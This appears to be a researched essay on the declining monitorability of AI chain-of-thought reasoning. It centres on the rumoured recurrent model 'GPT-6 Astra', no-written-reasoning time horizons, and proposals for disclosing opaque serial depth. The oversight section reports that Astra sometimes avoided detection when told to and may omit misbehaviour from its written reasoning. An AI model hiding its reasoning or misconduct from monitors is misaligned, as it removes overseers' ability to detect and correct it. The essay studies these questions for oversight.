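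Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour and asks whether looping is connected to hidden reasoning. According to a Sify article, Raschka finds the connection much weaker than some headlines suggested.

OpenAI employees had a different worry, that rivals might wrongly believe OpenAI had given up readable reasoning and give it up themselves. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" started by confused reporting.

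### How much can models do without writing?

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and puzzles. In this project, which Redwood took part in, they prevented the models from writing any reasoning before answering and estimated how long people need for the tasks that each model gets right half the time.

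Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could complete tasks about three minutes long. That length had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% range of 167 to 691 days. When models are allowed to write out their reasoning, the length of software tasks they can complete has doubled about every 182 days, so most recent progress has come from written reasoning.

The three-minute estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from under one minute to about an hour. Many tasks had no data on how long people took to solve them, and the researchers filled some of the gaps with estimates from an AI model. They also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed to solve each problem. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could do the equivalent of about 1,500 tokens of reasoning without writing it out, and the figure had doubled every 437 days. The two measures agree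 fairly well on the trend.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex long-term planning. From their trend, they projected about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

Astra seems to have reached that point already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 of the same sets of tasks and puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on ten of the sets, so those sets could not show where its ability ends. Calculating directly from the short-answer tasks gave two and a half hours. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. A different number of imaginary sets would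 have changed the result considerably.

AISI's tests also suggest this. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that take such a student about six minutes. AISI had warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

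Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, or about 2.8 years at the earlier rate. Astra came out about five months after the last models in Ward and colleagues' data, so it was more than two years ahead of the trend. Because the doubling time is uncertain, the lead could be from about one to five years. This is less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted, but people who relied on written reasoning had much less time to prepare than the trend had suggested.

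### Is the architecture responsible?

Tomek Korbak, by then working on the problem at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages from *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that give several causes: models now mix reasoning with tool use and conversation, they manage their own reasoning better, and better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they write nothing.

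OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) gives the architecture a larger role. It examines two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase that control. Reasoning without writing improves with lower perplexity in the pre-trained model and with some changes to the architecture.

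OpenAI's researchers call their two signs imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other evidence. Perplexity is the loss expressed as the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lowering it is the main aim of pre-training. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in its own models.

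If this is right, a ban on recurrence would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it. The yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues found began long before the Astra reports. But perplexity does not obviously explain why Astra was so far above the trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress would have brought Astra to between five and nine minutes on AISI's mathematics problems, while AISI's early estimate was 30 minutes. The essay tentatively attributes the difference to recurrent depth, changes in training, or both.

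Astra's results on separate tasks offer a clue. Extra depth should help most where each step needs the result of the one before:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Looking up a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
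| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The large gains on chains and the small one on crosswords fit an increase in depth. The Sudoku result does not, since Sudoku also needs many steps in a row, though it may need far more than either model can manage. A smarter model of the same depth might show a similar pattern. Redwood considers the cause unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI could settle the question by training two versions of a model that differ only in looping and publishing how each performs without writing out its reasoning.

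### How much has oversight suffered?

OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to the LessWrong essay, monitors that look only at actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, so people can still see what Astra does when its chain of thought doesn't reveal why.

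OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, which has become less informative. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that it writes less of its misbehaviour in its chain of thought. The objection is weaker for behaviour visible in the model's actions.

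The decline seems to extend beyond one model. AISI has used its tests of unreleased systems to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Written reasoning was never a full record of what happens inside a model, and Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that monitoring it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Even so, an incomplete record helped investigators reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to mislead a monitor on tasks that they could do only by writing out their reasoning. The record is most reliable on such tasks, and extra depth reduces their number.

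### Would much more recurrence pay?

Latent reasoning may not be worth the computation it requires at scale. It trains slowly, and xuan doubted for similar reasons that anyone would soon run 100 passes for each token. Companies that sell AI agents also need to find out why an agent went wrong. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. The LessWrong essay adds that careless developers may face it too, because customers will not want a system they can't rely on.

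These are reasons to expect companies to hesitate, but they don't show that recurrence fails. If the reports are correct, a leading company already finds a small amount of recurrence worth using. A method that does poorly with a few passes on a small model might do well with many passes on a large one, much as the transformer did better against the LSTM at larger scale. A developer that gains from two passes has a reason to try four, and may accept each increase because it reduces monitorability only slightly.

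### Reading internal states directly

If models reason in internal states, researchers might translate those states into text. A simple tool, the logit lens, treats the state from a middle layer as if it came from the last one, which shows the word the model would write if it stopped there. Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in 2026, turn an internal state into a written description that preserves as much of the state's information as possible.

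Redwood does not count such translations as readable steps when it calculates depth. Training pushes the text to carry information about the state, but that information may not match the ordinary meaning of the words. A chain of thought has an advantage here because the model learned to write it by imitating people.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing any translation on a task where researchers already know some fact about how the model reached its answer, and checking whether a reader can work out that fact from the text alone. A translation that passed many such tests would make recurrence much less worrying. OpenAI has said it is looking into monitoring based on internal states, but Korbak said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute yet.

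Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's final output. The stage needs no human labels or monitor. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose written reasoning had become less useful for different reasons. This might reverse some of the damage from training, but a model with great opaque depth could still solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

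### Disclosing depth

Outsiders had to judge Astra from an anonymous source and a few social media posts. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, compared this to arguing online about a company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He called for independent experts to examine the architecture of leading models.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, suggests that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include prototypes used only internally, because it is easier to abandon a design before building products on it. An outside body would verify the figures, perhaps by interviewing staff, so that companies would not have to hand over their designs. Companies would also share evidence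 about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they weigh it against performance.

Depth suits this purpose because a company can calculate it from a model's design before training starts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that calculates depth in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than their careful hand calculations. Redwood suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. Pachocki also gave a multiple, but of a model whose depth outsiders can't calculate.

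A single depth figure can still mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth from long chains of very small calculations, which Redwood considers a flaw in its definition of depth. AI agents that pass each other internal states instead of text could communicate in ways people can't read, and this would add little depth, so Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. It suggests measuring how well models perform without written reasoning too, because depth doesn't capture improvements that come from lower perplexity.

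OpenAI, too, promises in the document it published with Astra not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but it does not give the limit as a number. NIST, by contrast, set a date for replacing 1024-bit RSA keys, so anyone could see whether people had met it.
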